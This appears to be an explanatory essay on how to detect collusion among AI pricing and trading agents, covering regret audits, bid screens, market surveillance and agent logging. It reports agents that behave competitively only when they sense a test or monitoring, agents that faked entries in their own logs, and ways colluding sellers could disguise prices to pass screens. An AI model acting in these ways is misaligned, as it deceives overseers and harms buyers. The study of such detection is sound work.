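Sellers can communicate through prices even when they can't talk to each other. Three American cases from the 1990s show what this looks like in public data.

Airlines submitted their fares to a shared database, run by the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which fed them to travel agents. An airline could enter a higher fare that would start in two weeks, see whether its rivals entered the same rise, and withdraw the fare if they did not. The airline lost no sales by proposing the rise, because no passenger could buy at that price yet. According to the Justice Department, which sued eight airlines and the company in 1992, airlines also used dates and footnote codes to link fares on different routes. If a rival cut fares on an airline's most valuable route, the airline could cut fares on one of the rival's valuable routes and mark both cuts with the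 same code. The final settlement, in 1994, restricted both practices.

Sales records would not have shown these exchanges, because many of the fares never took effect. An investigator studying AI sellers should therefore save records of offers as well as sales, and count how often a seller posts a price and withdraws it before anyone can buy.

In a US auction of radio spectrum in 1996 and 1997, some bidders used the last digits of their bids to send messages to rivals. Two telephone companies, U S West and McLeod, were competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which had the market number 378. Most bids were in whole thousands of dollars, but U S West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa that McLeod had been winning. McLeod then stopped bidding for Rochester. *Collusive Bidding* (Cramton and Schwartz, 2000) found that only a small fraction of bidders regularly used such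 codes or retaliated in this way, but those bidders won more than 40% of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it.

An analyst who looks hard enough for codes in past bids will find some by chance. The auction covered 493 market areas, so a bid with three random final digits would match the number of one of them about half the time. The chance of matching the one area the two companies were competing for was only 1 in 1,000, and U S West's bids matched it twice. The investigator should decide which numbers would count as a message before searching the bids. An auctioneer can prevent this kind of signal by letting bidders choose only from preset amounts.

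The sign of coordination among dealers on the Nasdaq stock market was that they avoided certain prices. Dealers at the time quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found almost no odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8, in the quotes for 70 of the 100 heavily traded stocks they examined. If dealers use only even eighths, the gap between their buying and selling prices, which is their income, is at least 25 cents.

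People like round numbers, so some shortage of odd eighths would be natural. Christie and Schultz therefore compared the stocks with similar ones on other American exchanges, where traders used all the eighths. Stronger evidence came after newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and the gap between buying and selling prices in those stocks fell by nearly half. A habit of rounding would be unlikely to vanish overnight in several stocks at once. Dealers might have changed their quotes out of fear of being accused, but the sudden narrowing shows that they could afford to quote smaller gaps.

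### How screens fail

Cost shocks cause many false alarms. The US Federal Trade Commission has long monitored petrol prices by comparing cities with reference cities that have too many sellers for collusion to be likely. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues reported in 2005 that the unusual prices the Commission had found either were short-lived or had an obvious explanation, such as a broken pipeline or a refinery shutdown. Cost shocks can also hide a cartel. If costs swing widely and the cartel passes on most of the change, its prices will vary enough to pass a variance screen.

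Changes in demand are hard to allow for because outsiders rarely see sales. When a festival fills every hotel in a town, competing hotels will raise their prices on the same day and keep them high until it ends, which can look like collusion. The natural comparison is with prices during the same festival before the hotels used pricing agents. When demand falls, sellers who collude may cut their prices and look as if they have started to compete.

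Shared software can make rival sellers' prices move together without collusion, but sellers can also use it to coordinate. Clark and Ershov point out that a program that takes data from several competitors and advises all of them could act as the hub of a cartel. Public prices alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases, and the German study could not establish whether rival stations used the same program.

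Simple pricing rules can also produce prices that look suspicious but benefit nobody. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes two Amazon pricing bots that reacted to each other until both listed a biology textbook for about $24 million. The prices were far above cost and each bot's price depended on the other's, but no one was going to buy the book.

Finally, colluders can learn how the screen works and disguise their prices. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues argue that a variance screen would remain useful even if cartels knew about it, because disguising a cartel means coordinating more price changes, which takes effort. Software may need little effort to do this. Suppose two sellers in the standard experimental market moved their prices together at random between $1.74 and $2.10, a range that includes the monopoly price. The coefficient of variation of their prices would be 0.094, almost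 the same as for perch prices after the cartel collapsed. Each seller would still earn about $31.50 and keep 80% of the gain from colluding.

A badly designed screen can help a cartel. If an authority investigates every market where prices suddenly collapse, a price war becomes more costly for every seller, so they have more reason not to provoke one by undercutting the cartel. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) propose using only "safe" tests, which competing firms will pass. They prove that screening with such tests creates no new ways to collude and in some settings makes collusion impossible to sustain. They also present evidence that real cartels adapt to regulators' oversight.

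Random price changes of this kind do not follow costs, so an investigator who can estimate what each seller paid for its stock can check whether prices moved when costs did. The investigator can also check whether a seller passed up profits that a non-colluding firm would have taken.

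## Testing whether a seller's conduct was competitive

An investigator can also ask whether a seller's conduct makes sense for a firm pursuing its own interest without coordinating with anyone. If it does, high prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. Otherwise, the seller has been passing up profit, and the investigator needs to find out why.

### Regret

Regret is the extra profit a seller could have made by choosing other prices while its rivals' prices stayed as they were. Suppose a seller with a cost of 6 per unit charged 10 and sold 50 units per period, earning 50 × (10 − 6) = 200. At a price of 9, with rivals' prices unchanged, it would have sold 80 units and earned 80 × (9 − 6) = 240. If no other price would have earned more, its regret is 40 per period.

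Regret in a single period is weak evidence of collusion, because no seller can predict demand exactly. But a competing seller that kept forgoing 40 per period would have good reason to try the lower price and stay there. A colluding seller has a reason not to, because it expects its rivals to respond and eliminate the gain. In the standard experimental market, when both sellers charge the monopoly price, each has a regret of about $7.40 per period, the amount it would gain by undercutting the other. When both charge the competitive price, their regret is zero.

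It also matters whether the more profitable price is higher or lower than the one the seller charged. A seller that charges 7 when 9 would have earned more also has regret, but its buyers have lost nothing.

Persistent regret can have innocent causes. The seller may not know that it would sell 80 units at a price of 9. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) examines sellers that estimate demand with a wrong model and then choose the best price according to that model. According to the title, this can lead to prices above the competitive level.

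Slow learning also produces regret, since an agent has to try bad prices to find good ones, but the average regret should shrink over time. If an agent forgoes 40 in profit per period for 100 periods and nothing afterwards, its average regret is 4 after 1,000 periods and 0.4 after 10,000. If a seller forgoes 40 every period because it never undercuts a collusive price, its average would stay at 40.

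Long-run aims are harder to separate from collusion. A seller may keep its price high to protect a luxury brand, or low to win repeat customers. It may also avoid cutting its price because it expects rivals to match the cut, and a colluder avoids price cuts for the same reason. Whether this counts as collusion depends on the definition, and measuring regret cannot answer the question.

### Calibrated regret

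*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes auditing sellers with calibrated regret, a stricter measure than simple regret. Simple regret compares a seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned over the whole period. Calibrated regret compares it with the most the seller could have earned by replacing each price separately, for example every 10 with a 9 and every 12 with an 11.

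The difference matters when a seller has private information. In an example from the 2024 paper, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1 and buys whichever offers the larger saving, if either does. Without private information, competing sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55. If the first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is also its rival's price.

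| First seller's prices, with the rival at 0.66 | Its average profit per buyer |
|---|---|
| 0.30 to low-value buyers, 0.66 to the rest | 0.178 |
| The best single price for everyone, about 0.52 | 0.177 |
| 0.30 to low-value buyers, 0.60 to the rest | 0.191 |

Charging any single price throughout would not have earned the seller more, so it has no simple regret. But it could have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66 and keeping its other prices the same, so its calibrated regret is positive.

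Simple regret can also fail as a test when neither seller has private information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) give an example in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. One seller uses a common type of learning algorithm, and the other leads it into high prices for a substantial share of the rounds. Both earn more than they would under competition, yet each one's simple regret shrinks towards zero.

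Calibrated regret does not penalise sellers for moving their prices together. Hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher during the week, and each may find it most profitable to charge more then. If so, none of them has any calibrated regret, however closely their prices match.

Some dependence between sellers' behaviour may even be unavoidable. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, illustrate this with a player choosing among three actions. Over 400 rounds, the payoffs are:

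| Action | Each of the first 200 rounds | Each of the last 200 rounds | Total if the player never switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −100 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hartline and colleagues construct games in which a player with no calibrated regret must earn at least 100, which it can do only by changing its action as conditions change. When another player's choices create those conditions, the first player's actions come to depend on those choices. A ban on every implicit exchange of information between pricing algorithms would therefore conflict with learning to compete. The authors concede that their games may not represent typical markets, but the result is still a reason not to treat dependence between two sellers' prices, by itself, as evidence of collusion.

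### How the audit works

Let c be the seller's unit cost, π(p) the probability that its algorithm chose price p in a given round, and x(p) the demand at that price. The average gain from replacing p with another price q is:

R(p, q) = average over all rounds of π(p) × [(q − c) × x(q) − (p − c) × x(p)]

The auditor finds the best replacement for each price and adds up the gains. The total is the calibrated regret.

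In any given round, nobody observes demand at the prices the seller did not charge, so the auditor estimates it from the algorithm's own random experiments. Suppose an agent charges 9 in a randomly chosen 10% of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, it charges 9 in 100 of them and makes 80 sales at that price. The auditor counts each of those sales ten times, which gives an estimate of 800 sales in 1,000 rounds, or a demand of 80%. The weighting works because the rounds at 9 are a random sample of all the rounds.

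| Input | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Every price the seller posted | The public in many markets, if someone recorded the changes |
| Sales at each posted price | The seller, and sometimes the platform |
| The probability the algorithm gave each price | The seller |
| A range of plausible costs | A regulator can estimate it, but only the seller knows the exact cost |

The auditor doesn't need to see the algorithm's source code or know the rivals' strategies. But the audit requires sales data, so an outsider who sees only prices can't run it.

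The 2024 version also required the algorithm to give every possible price some chance of being chosen in every round, but the 2025 version drops this requirement. For a price the seller never tries, the auditor assumes the highest demand consistent with the data, which is the demand at the next lower price the seller did try. Hartline and colleagues call the result pessimistic regret.

Suppose the possible prices are 8, 9 and 10, the cost is 6, and the seller never tries 9. It sells in 70% of rounds at 8 and in 50% at 10, so it earns 2.0 per round at 10. The auditor assumes that the seller would also have sold in 70% of rounds at 9, earning 2.1, so it appears to forgo 0.1 whenever it charges 10. If the true demand at 9 was 60%, the seller would have earned only 1.8, and 10 was its most profitable price. The seller could show this by occasionally charging 9.

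The 2025 version also lets an auditor estimate the algorithm's probabilities from its recent prices, provided the probabilities change slowly. Sellers would then not have to hand them over, but the auditor would need some other assurance that they change slowly.

### The threshold and the amount of data

The auditor calculates regret at every plausible cost, takes the lowest figure and adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target level r. With enough data, a seller whose pessimistic regret at its true cost is at most r will very probably pass, and one whose pessimistic regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost will very probably fail. The test guarantees neither result for sellers in between.

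This number of rounds is always enough:

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/m + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest of them, α is the accepted error rate, and m is the smallest probability with which the algorithm uses any price it tries. With ten prices up to 1, a target regret of 0.05, and both α and m at 5%, the formula gives:

2 × 8.29 × 200² × 21² ≈ 290 million rounds

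If each visitor to an online shop counts as one round, auditing a shop with a million visitors a day would take about ten months. Halving the target regret would quadruple the time. Fewer rounds may be enough in practice, since the formula covers the worst case. Still, Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their audit suits only online markets with very frequent transactions.

### What a pass certifies

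A pass means that, for at least one plausible cost, the seller earned nearly all the profit that its prices and sales show was available. The result depends heavily on which costs the auditor treats as plausible. If the seller in the first example had a cost of 8 instead of 6, it would have earned 100 by charging 10 and only 80 by charging 9, so it would have no regret. The two prices earn the same profit at a cost of about 7.33. If the auditor accepts costs above that, the seller can pass while charging too much.

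Hartline and colleagues showed in 2025 that the result of an audit can depend on what the auditor assumes about the seller's cost. They simulated two Q-learning sellers with true costs of 0.1 and 0.2. After a million rounds, the sellers usually charged 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, an auditor who knew the true cost would have flagged the seller, but one who considered 0.3 plausible would not have.

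This comparison left out the margin of error. The agents gave most prices a probability of only about 1 in 1,900, so at a 5% error rate the margin would have been about 150. No seller could have passed the full audit after a million rounds, whether or not it was competing.

Whether a seller's conduct looks competitive depends on its costs, so an investigator can work out which costs would make it look competitive. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar method for finding the combinations of private values and regret that fit a bidder's record in advertising auctions. In the first example, an outsider with sales figures who knew that the wholesale price was about 6 could reject the claim that the seller's costs were above 7.33.

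A pass also applies only to the conduct in the records. If a seller tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one, and gets the competitive one, the seller passes. Hartline and colleagues accept this, and show that it is impossible to determine from observed data what the algorithm would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

A seller can fail the test because its regret has an innocent cause, or because it tried too few prices to prove that its regret was low. Hartline and colleagues reply that good pricing algorithms are readily available and that a profit-seeking firm has no sound reason to use one that doesn't optimise. This is a reasonable argument for requiring sellers to pass, but a failure is still not strong evidence of collusion, because firms do sometimes use bad software.

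### Tests for bids

Public tenders give outsiders some of the information they lack about shops. If the lowest bid wins and the auctioneer publishes every bid, anyone can work out whether a firm would still have won with a different bid. Chassang, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2022) use this method in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*.

One suspicious pattern is a shortage of losing bids close to the winning bid. Suppose a firm with a cost of 80 per contract wins 30 contracts by bidding 100 each time, for a profit of 30 × 20 = 600. If it had bid 102, it would have lost only those contracts on which a rival bid between 100 and 102.

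| Contracts with a rival bid between 100 and 102 | Contracts the firm still wins at 102 | Profit at 102 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 660 |
| 1 | 29 | 638 |
| 3 | 27 | 594 |

If a firm won with no rival bids close to its own, or only one, it could have earned more by raising its bids. A competing firm would normally raise them until the risk of losing contracts outweighed the higher price. A cartel can produce a gap between the winning bid and the rest because its other members bid safely above the chosen winner.

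A single winning bid can't show whether a firm was competing, because the firm didn't know what its rivals would bid. Over many tenders, however, the firm should learn how often a slightly higher bid would lose.

The tests are "robust" because the investigator gives the bidder the benefit of the doubt about everything outsiders can't see. In the example, if there are no close bids, a higher bid would be more profitable whatever the firm's costs were. With one close bid, a higher bid would be more profitable unless the firm's costs were below 42. An investigator who thinks costs could be that low should not flag the firm. The tests also allow costs to differ between contracts, which the Hartline audit does not. To allow for this, the investigator considers raising or lowering all of a firm's bids by the same percentage.

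This caution makes the test less likely to flag competitive bidders with unusual costs or information, which matters because honest firms greatly outnumber cartels in most markets. It also lets more cartels pass. A cartel that knows about the test can have one member bid just above the chosen winner, which removes the gap. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the bidders competed.

### High prices without threats

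The main objection to regret tests is that a seller can pass while buyers pay nearly the monopoly price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* considers two sellers that enter a market in turn. The first deploys a learning algorithm whose regret, and possibly calibrated regret, shrinks towards zero. The second then chooses the pricing policy that earns it the most against that algorithm. The paper proves that both sellers earn a substantial share of the monopoly revenue, provided the second does at least as well as it would with random prices.

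The second entrant can keep prices high without threatening anyone, by drawing its prices from a fixed list and ignoring its rival. For example, suppose each buyer will pay up to 10 and buys from the cheaper seller, prices are whole numbers, and production costs nothing. The second entrant charges 10 or 5 at random, with equal probability.

The learning algorithm can charge 9 and win half the buyers, earning 4.5 on average, or charge 4 and win them all, earning 4. No other price does better, so it learns to charge 9. The second entrant earns 2.5 on average by selling at 5. Buyers pay an average of 4.5 + 2.5 = 7, although competition would bring the price close to zero. Revenue is similarly high in the paper's numerical results, at least about 74% of the monopoly level.

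The learning seller has no regret in this example and would pass an audit, but the second entrant would fail. Since its rival is charging 9, the second entrant could have charged 8 every time and earned 8 instead of 2.5, so its regret is 5.5. It doesn't charge 8 because its rival would soon learn to charge 7, and the two would undercut each other until prices collapsed. Its restraint therefore resembles a colluder's, even though its rival has never threatened it.

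The paper concludes that economists may need to widen their definition of collusion to include high prices that don't depend on threats. It finds that in the simplest market, where the seller with the lowest price gets every customer, prices become competitive if both sellers use one of several common learning algorithms.

### The defenders' reply

Hartline and colleagues answered the objection in 2025. Their audit would catch the second entrant, because the entrant's calibrated regret does not shrink towards zero. If both sellers have to pass the audit, prices cannot stay above the competitive level. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* similarly concludes that this protection depends on both sellers having low calibrated regret.

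The reply is convincing if the rule covers every seller. It is weaker if an investigator has records from only one seller, or if the law exempts small firms or prices set by people. In those cases, if one seller passes the test, that shows the seller competed, but not that the market is competitive.

The audit also does not reveal why a seller failed. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* points out that a seller that strategically commits to a high price looks the same as one that picked the price without knowing whether it was good. It proposes regulating competitive behaviour rather than collusion, because only the former is easy to define for a single seller. Both sellers then fail the audit, and the regulator does not have to decide which one acted strategically, but an investigator who wants to establish coordination still has to make that distinction.

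### Using a disturbance

Regret measures what a seller could have gained if its rivals had not responded. To learn whether the rivals would have responded, an investigator needs to see something disturb the market.

Suppose the seller in the first example cuts its price from 10 to 9 and gains 40 in the first period. If its rivals then cut their own prices so far that it earns 180 instead of 200 in each of the next three periods, it loses 60 and ends up 20 worse off than if it had not cut. The seller therefore had no real opportunity to gain the 40 that its regret measures, and the rivals' response explains why it kept its price at 10.

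| Disturbance | What competing rivals would do | What would suggest coordination |
|---|---|---|
| An outage freezes one seller's price at a high level | Keep charging their most profitable price | They undercut once they notice that the seller can't respond |
| A new seller enters with a low price | Cut as far as the lost sales justify | They cut further, then raise prices together when the newcomer leaves or falls into line |
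| One seller's costs fall | Follow part of its price cut | The seller doesn't lower its price, or the rivals punish it for doing so |
| A regulator arranges for one seller to cut its price | Follow part of the cut | They match or exceed the cut, then return to the high price |

None of the responses in the last column is conclusive evidence of collusion. A large firm may fight a newcomer without colluding with anyone, and a seller may be slow to notice that its costs have fallen.

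The disturbance has to be unrelated to anything else that affects the rivals' prices. An outage at a cloud company is a poor test if it also stopped the rivals' agents, and so is a fall in the price of oil, because it lowers everyone's costs. The rivals must be able to see the price change, and it should be large enough to provoke a response, since some agents in laboratory experiments did not respond to small price cuts. The investigator needs frequent price records from before and after the disturbance, and an estimate of how far a rival would follow the change in that market if it were competing.

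A regulator's controlled price cut meets the first requirement best, because the regulator can choose the dates and places at random. Suppose a chain agrees to cut its price in one town from each of ten pairs of similar towns, chosen by coin toss. If the rival ignored the cuts, there would be only a 1 in 1,024 chance of its price falling further in the chosen town in all ten pairs. That result would therefore show that the rival reacts to the chain. Whether the reaction looks like punishment would depend on its size and on whether it makes the cut unprofitable. The regulator would need the chain's cooperation, and probably a way to compensate it for lost profit.

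### When an agent recognises the test

An agent that recognises a test may behave competitively until the test ends. Hartline and colleagues raised a related concern in 2024 about regulators who test a pricing algorithm on simulated market data. The regulator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so a seller could hide collusion in the rest. They give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars had software that reduced emissions during official tests. For this reason, they prefer to audit records from real trading.

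Language-model agents may behave competitively when they detect a test, even if nobody programmed them to. In the experiments with DeepSeek-R1 agents, merely mentioning monitoring in the instructions reduced the sellers' profits. Agents might recognize a test from a new storefront with no sales history or a price cut that lasts exactly a week.

A regulator can make a test harder to recognise by having an established seller make the price cuts, varying their size and length, and telling as few people as possible about the test. It can also compare how the rival responds to test cuts and to ordinary ones, such as clearance sales. If the rival regularly punishes ordinary cuts but ignores similar test cuts, its agent may be recognising the tests, and the regulator should give more weight to its responses to ordinary cuts.

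## Monitoring by exchanges, platforms and regulators

Stock exchanges, poker sites and social networks monitor all their users continuously, using records that outsiders never see, whereas a regulator's controlled price cut tests one seller for a few weeks. Securities markets have the most developed monitoring system. It is also the closest existing model for monitoring AI agents, because most securities trading is already electronic.

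### One suspicious pattern, from order to case

Suppose a company's shares trade at $10.02. An agent using account X places orders to sell 50,000 shares slightly above that price. Other traders expect the price to fall and lower their offers. Four seconds later, an agent using account Y, at a different broker, buys 5,000 shares at $9.97 on another exchange. Within a second, the first agent cancels its orders, none of which has traded, and the price recovers. The second agent has gained about $250. The two agents do this 40 times in a month, gaining about $10,000, and swap roles the next month.

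| Observer | What it can see |
|---|---|
| The public, through market data | Large sell orders appear and vanish while the price dips, with no account names |
| X's broker | A customer who cancels nearly every order |
| Y's broker | A customer who buys at good prices |
| Either exchange | Half of the pattern |
| A regulator with combined records | Both halves in order, with a code for each customer |

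In the US, the combined record is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database to which exchanges and brokers report orders, changes, cancellations and trades in shares and share options. It took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Regulators used to piece together trading patterns from separate sources, which was slow and prone to error. According to the *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, the CAT is now regulators' only source of order-level information across markets.

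The investigator next checks whether X and Y belong to the same customer. A broker converts a customer's social security number into a code, and a separate part of the CAT converts that code into an identifier the broker never learns. The same person has the same identifier at every broker. If X and Y share an identifier, a single trader is manipulating the price through two accounts. Otherwise, the investigator needs evidence that two customers coordinated.

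The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026) ended the reporting of customers' names, addresses and birth years to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) and provided for deleting those already stored, to limit the damage from a security breach. A regulator who wants the name behind a customer identifier now has to ask the broker. US senators had warned that removing personal data could make it harder to pursue bad actors. CAT LLC (2025), the company that runs the database, replied that regulators could still use the identifier to follow a customer across brokers and exchanges. The reply is convincing for detecting collusion, because the pattern shows up without names, but requesting a name delays each case and alerts the broker.

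Surveillance software might raise an alert when one account repeatedly cancels large orders just after another account trades on the opposite side. Suppose account X cancelled orders at 400 separate moments in a month, and account Y made 60 purchases. The month had twenty trading days of six and a half hours, or 468,000 seconds. If Y had bought at random moments, we would expect about 60 × 400/468,000 = 0.05 purchases in the second before a cancellation, compared with the 40 in the records.

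An analyst still has to review the alert, though, because traders don't act at random moments. A market maker (a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell) cancels orders whenever prices move, and a bargain hunter may buy during the same dips. The analyst would compare X and Y with other pairs of equally active accounts, check for news, and see whether X ever let its large orders trade. The swapped roles are the hardest to explain innocently, because they compensate X for orders that earned it nothing.

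Staffing limits how sensitive the alerts can be. If each review takes 20 minutes, five analysts can review about 24,000 alerts a year, so a threshold that produces 100,000 will leave most of them unread. In a good programme, analysts record the outcome of each alert and also review a random sample of activity below the threshold to find what the alerts miss.

In the EU, the Market Abuse Regulation requires trading venues, and firms that arrange or execute trades, to run surveillance of this kind using both software and human analysis. If an analyst reasonably suspects manipulation, the venue or firm must send a suspicious transaction and order report to the national regulator without delay. This duty also covers attempted manipulation and cancelled orders. It must not tip off the customer, and it must keep its analysis for five years even if it decides not to report, so that a regulator can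 check whether it has been dismissing alerts too easily.

One broker's report covers only half of the pattern, so the regulator has to combine it with the other half. The regulator can then demand the customers' messages, contracts and software records. If AI agents placed the orders, the most useful records would be the agents' instructions and logs, including any reasoning text the firms kept. Until it has these records, the regulator can show that the accounts acted together but may not know whether anyone planned it.

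#### The rules in 2026

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take control of the CAT from the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator and pay for it with money from Congress. It wants to do this partly because the database costs far more than it expected. It had estimated about $56 million a year, but the initial budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. The SEC also concluded that having 29 owners makes the database difficult to administer. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that firms would still submit substantially the same information, and that current reporting continues while the proposal is pending.

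The EU's surveillance duty also remains in force. The EU's 2024 Listing Act changed when companies must disclose inside information and provided for national regulators to exchange order data. The main disclosure changes apply from June 2026. European order records include a code for the algorithm that made a trading decision, which the CAT's customer identifier does not provide. But each firm assigns its own codes, so two firms that license the same program will record it under different codes, and the records won't identify it as a common cause of their trading.

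### What a poker site can see

Poker sites forbid players to work as partners, but a single odd move rarely proves collusion. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) therefore looks for the effect of collusion instead of a particular style of play. It measures how much one player's choices benefit another.

Before and after each move, a program estimates how much every player can expect to win. The difference is the effect of that move. Adding up the effects of a player's moves over many hands gives one row of a "collusion table". In this invented example, the figures are chips per 100 hands:

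| Whose choices | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +5 | −6 |
| B | +6 | 0 | −6 |
| C | −2 | −2 | +4 |

Each row adds up to zero because one player's gain is another's loss. C plays normally, helping itself and hurting both opponents. A and B gain almost nothing from their own choices but give each other 11 chips, all at C's expense. The table counts only changes caused by players' moves, not the luck of the deal.

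The researchers tested the measure on poker programs, including some they had built to collude, and the colluding pairs stood out. The measure's main advantage over a list of suspicious moves is that it does not need a description of how colluders play.

It does need every player's cards, including those of players who folded. Suppose B raises with a worthless hand to make C fold, then folds to A. A spectator never learns what B held, so the raise looks like an ordinary bluff. The site, which dealt the cards, can see that B's raise helped only A.

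Bad players also give chips away, but usually to the whole table, and they get little back. Two copies of one AI model are harder to judge, because they might share a weakness that happens to help both. A site can test for this by seating the copies together with no way to recognise each other and checking whether the pattern persists.

A marketplace could apply the same idea to prices. In the standard experimental market, a seller that keeps the monopoly price gives up the $7.40 it could gain by undercutting, and this leaves its rival about $13.70 better off. The marketplace has the sales figures needed to estimate both amounts. As with regret, a seller that sets its prices badly could also give its rival a large benefit.

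### Social platforms and outside researchers

A social platform can link accounts through shared devices, login addresses and payment details, even if their posts have nothing in common. It can also act without proving an agreement. Meta's policy on "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" covers coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate in which fake accounts are central, and Meta removes the accounts regardless of what they post.

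This rule works poorly for agents because an honestly labelled agent can still collude. About half the names on the German wiki referred openly to OpenAI. A rule for agents would have to prohibit the coordination itself, which means deciding which kinds of cooperation to allow.

Meta's public reports usually include how many accounts it removed, how many followers they had, how much they spent on advertisements and which country they came from, along with some sample posts. They include much less of the technical evidence linking the accounts, since that would help the next campaign avoid detection. Readers therefore cannot check how many innocent accounts Meta removed. Removal also takes the posts off the public site, but for several years Twitter released the posts of campaigns it had removed, and researchers used them to test their detection methods.

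Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers another way to get data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator can approve researchers who belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. The platform must then provide the non-public data they need to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. It can ask for changes to a request if sharing the data would endanger security or trade secrets. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

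Researchers who meet fewer conditions, including some at nonprofits, can ask for data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the platform X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

Coordinated agents on a large social network fit the law well, because it requires platforms to consider automated exploitation of their services. Price collusion on a marketplace fits less easily, and a researcher would probably have to present it as a threat to consumer protection. DseWiki is far too small for the law to cover. Vetting takes time, so Article 40 is more useful for studying a finished campaign than for catching an active one.

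### Identifying agents

Exchanges and poker sites can require all participants to accept their rules. Reid and colleagues distinguish such shared environments from the open internet, where agents interact under no common authority. They list standards for agent identity as one of the gaps.

Signed web requests would help most with attribution. An agent's operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with a matching public key that the operator has published. OpenAI already signs requests from its ChatGPT agent this way. On DseWiki, nearly all the edits came from Azure addresses that any Azure customer could have used. Signatures would have tied the edits to whoever held the key, but they would have distinguished OpenAI's own agents from its customers' agents only if the two used different keys.

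An operator can evade the system by not signing its agents' traffic. A missing signature means little while most automated traffic is unsigned, and a site that refuses unsigned agents must first distinguish them from human visitors. Signing would also reduce privacy if each user had a separate key, because websites could track that person's agent across the internet. A single key for a whole company reveals little about its users.

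With registered identities, investigators could tell how many independent parties took part. If 3,700 names all carried one operator's code, investigators would know not to count them as 3,700 separate participants. A register that also listed each agent's AI model would help investigators choose a null model, because they could compare competing sellers with unrelated sellers that use the same AI model.

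Idowu and colleagues point out that developers can copy an agent or change it slightly at almost no cost, giving it a clean record under a new name. This is a serious objection to registering agents, but it is weaker if the identity belongs to the operator, as the CAT's identifier belongs to the customer and not the account. Online marketplaces in the EU must already collect identifying information from their traders, so adding a code for each trader's agents would be a modest step.

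Lasting identities would also make penalties work. Idowu and colleagues suggest first restricting a colluding agent to low-value transactions, then suspending it, then banning it, but all three penalties fail if the agent can return under a new identity.

People could still evade a register by using shell companies or borrowed identities, or by running a model on their own computer. A central list of who runs which agent would also attract hackers and could expose people who use agents to ask about their health or politics. The CAT's compromise, in which a code links activity by default and a regulator has to request the name behind it, would reduce that risk. Limiting registration to agents that sell, bid or trade would reduce it further.

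### Keeping logs of what agents exchange

A retained log of messages and actions would strengthen the inference that agents behaving similarly had communicated. It would show whether one agent received another's message before acting, which public posts often cannot show. Finding no messages in the log would also be much stronger evidence against explicit collusion within the logged system than finding none in public posts.

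A separate system should write the log, because agents can fake entries in their own records, as some did in the Hugging Face case. The company could also deposit a hash of each day's file with an outside body, so that later changes would be detectable without revealing the contents. The hash would not prove that the original log was complete, and the log would not include messages that agents exchanged on another service.

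Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The Consolidated Audit Trail's operating budget for 2026 is about $156 million, or roughly $1 per million events at 2024 volumes, although an agent's message can be much longer than a stock order. Privacy is a bigger problem, because an agent's log may contain its user's emails, finances or medical questions. A company could keep the times, senders and recipients for years but delete the text after a few months unless an alert had flagged it. An investigator who arrived after the deletion could then show that two agents had communicated, but not that they had colluded.

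### When developers report incidents

On 16 September 2026, the company behind the wiki agents published the reporting rules it had promised. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with reports on six cases, misalignment being the industry's word for behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

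| Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Needs a larger investigation | None |

The most serious cases are likely to fall into the last group. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face would have been in it, because the group is mainly for complex cases involving third parties. The wiki episode also involved other people's sites, so it might have had no deadline either. The EU code of practice that OpenAI has signed is stricter in the cases it covers. Constantin gives its limits as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm, counted from when the company becomes aware of the incident.

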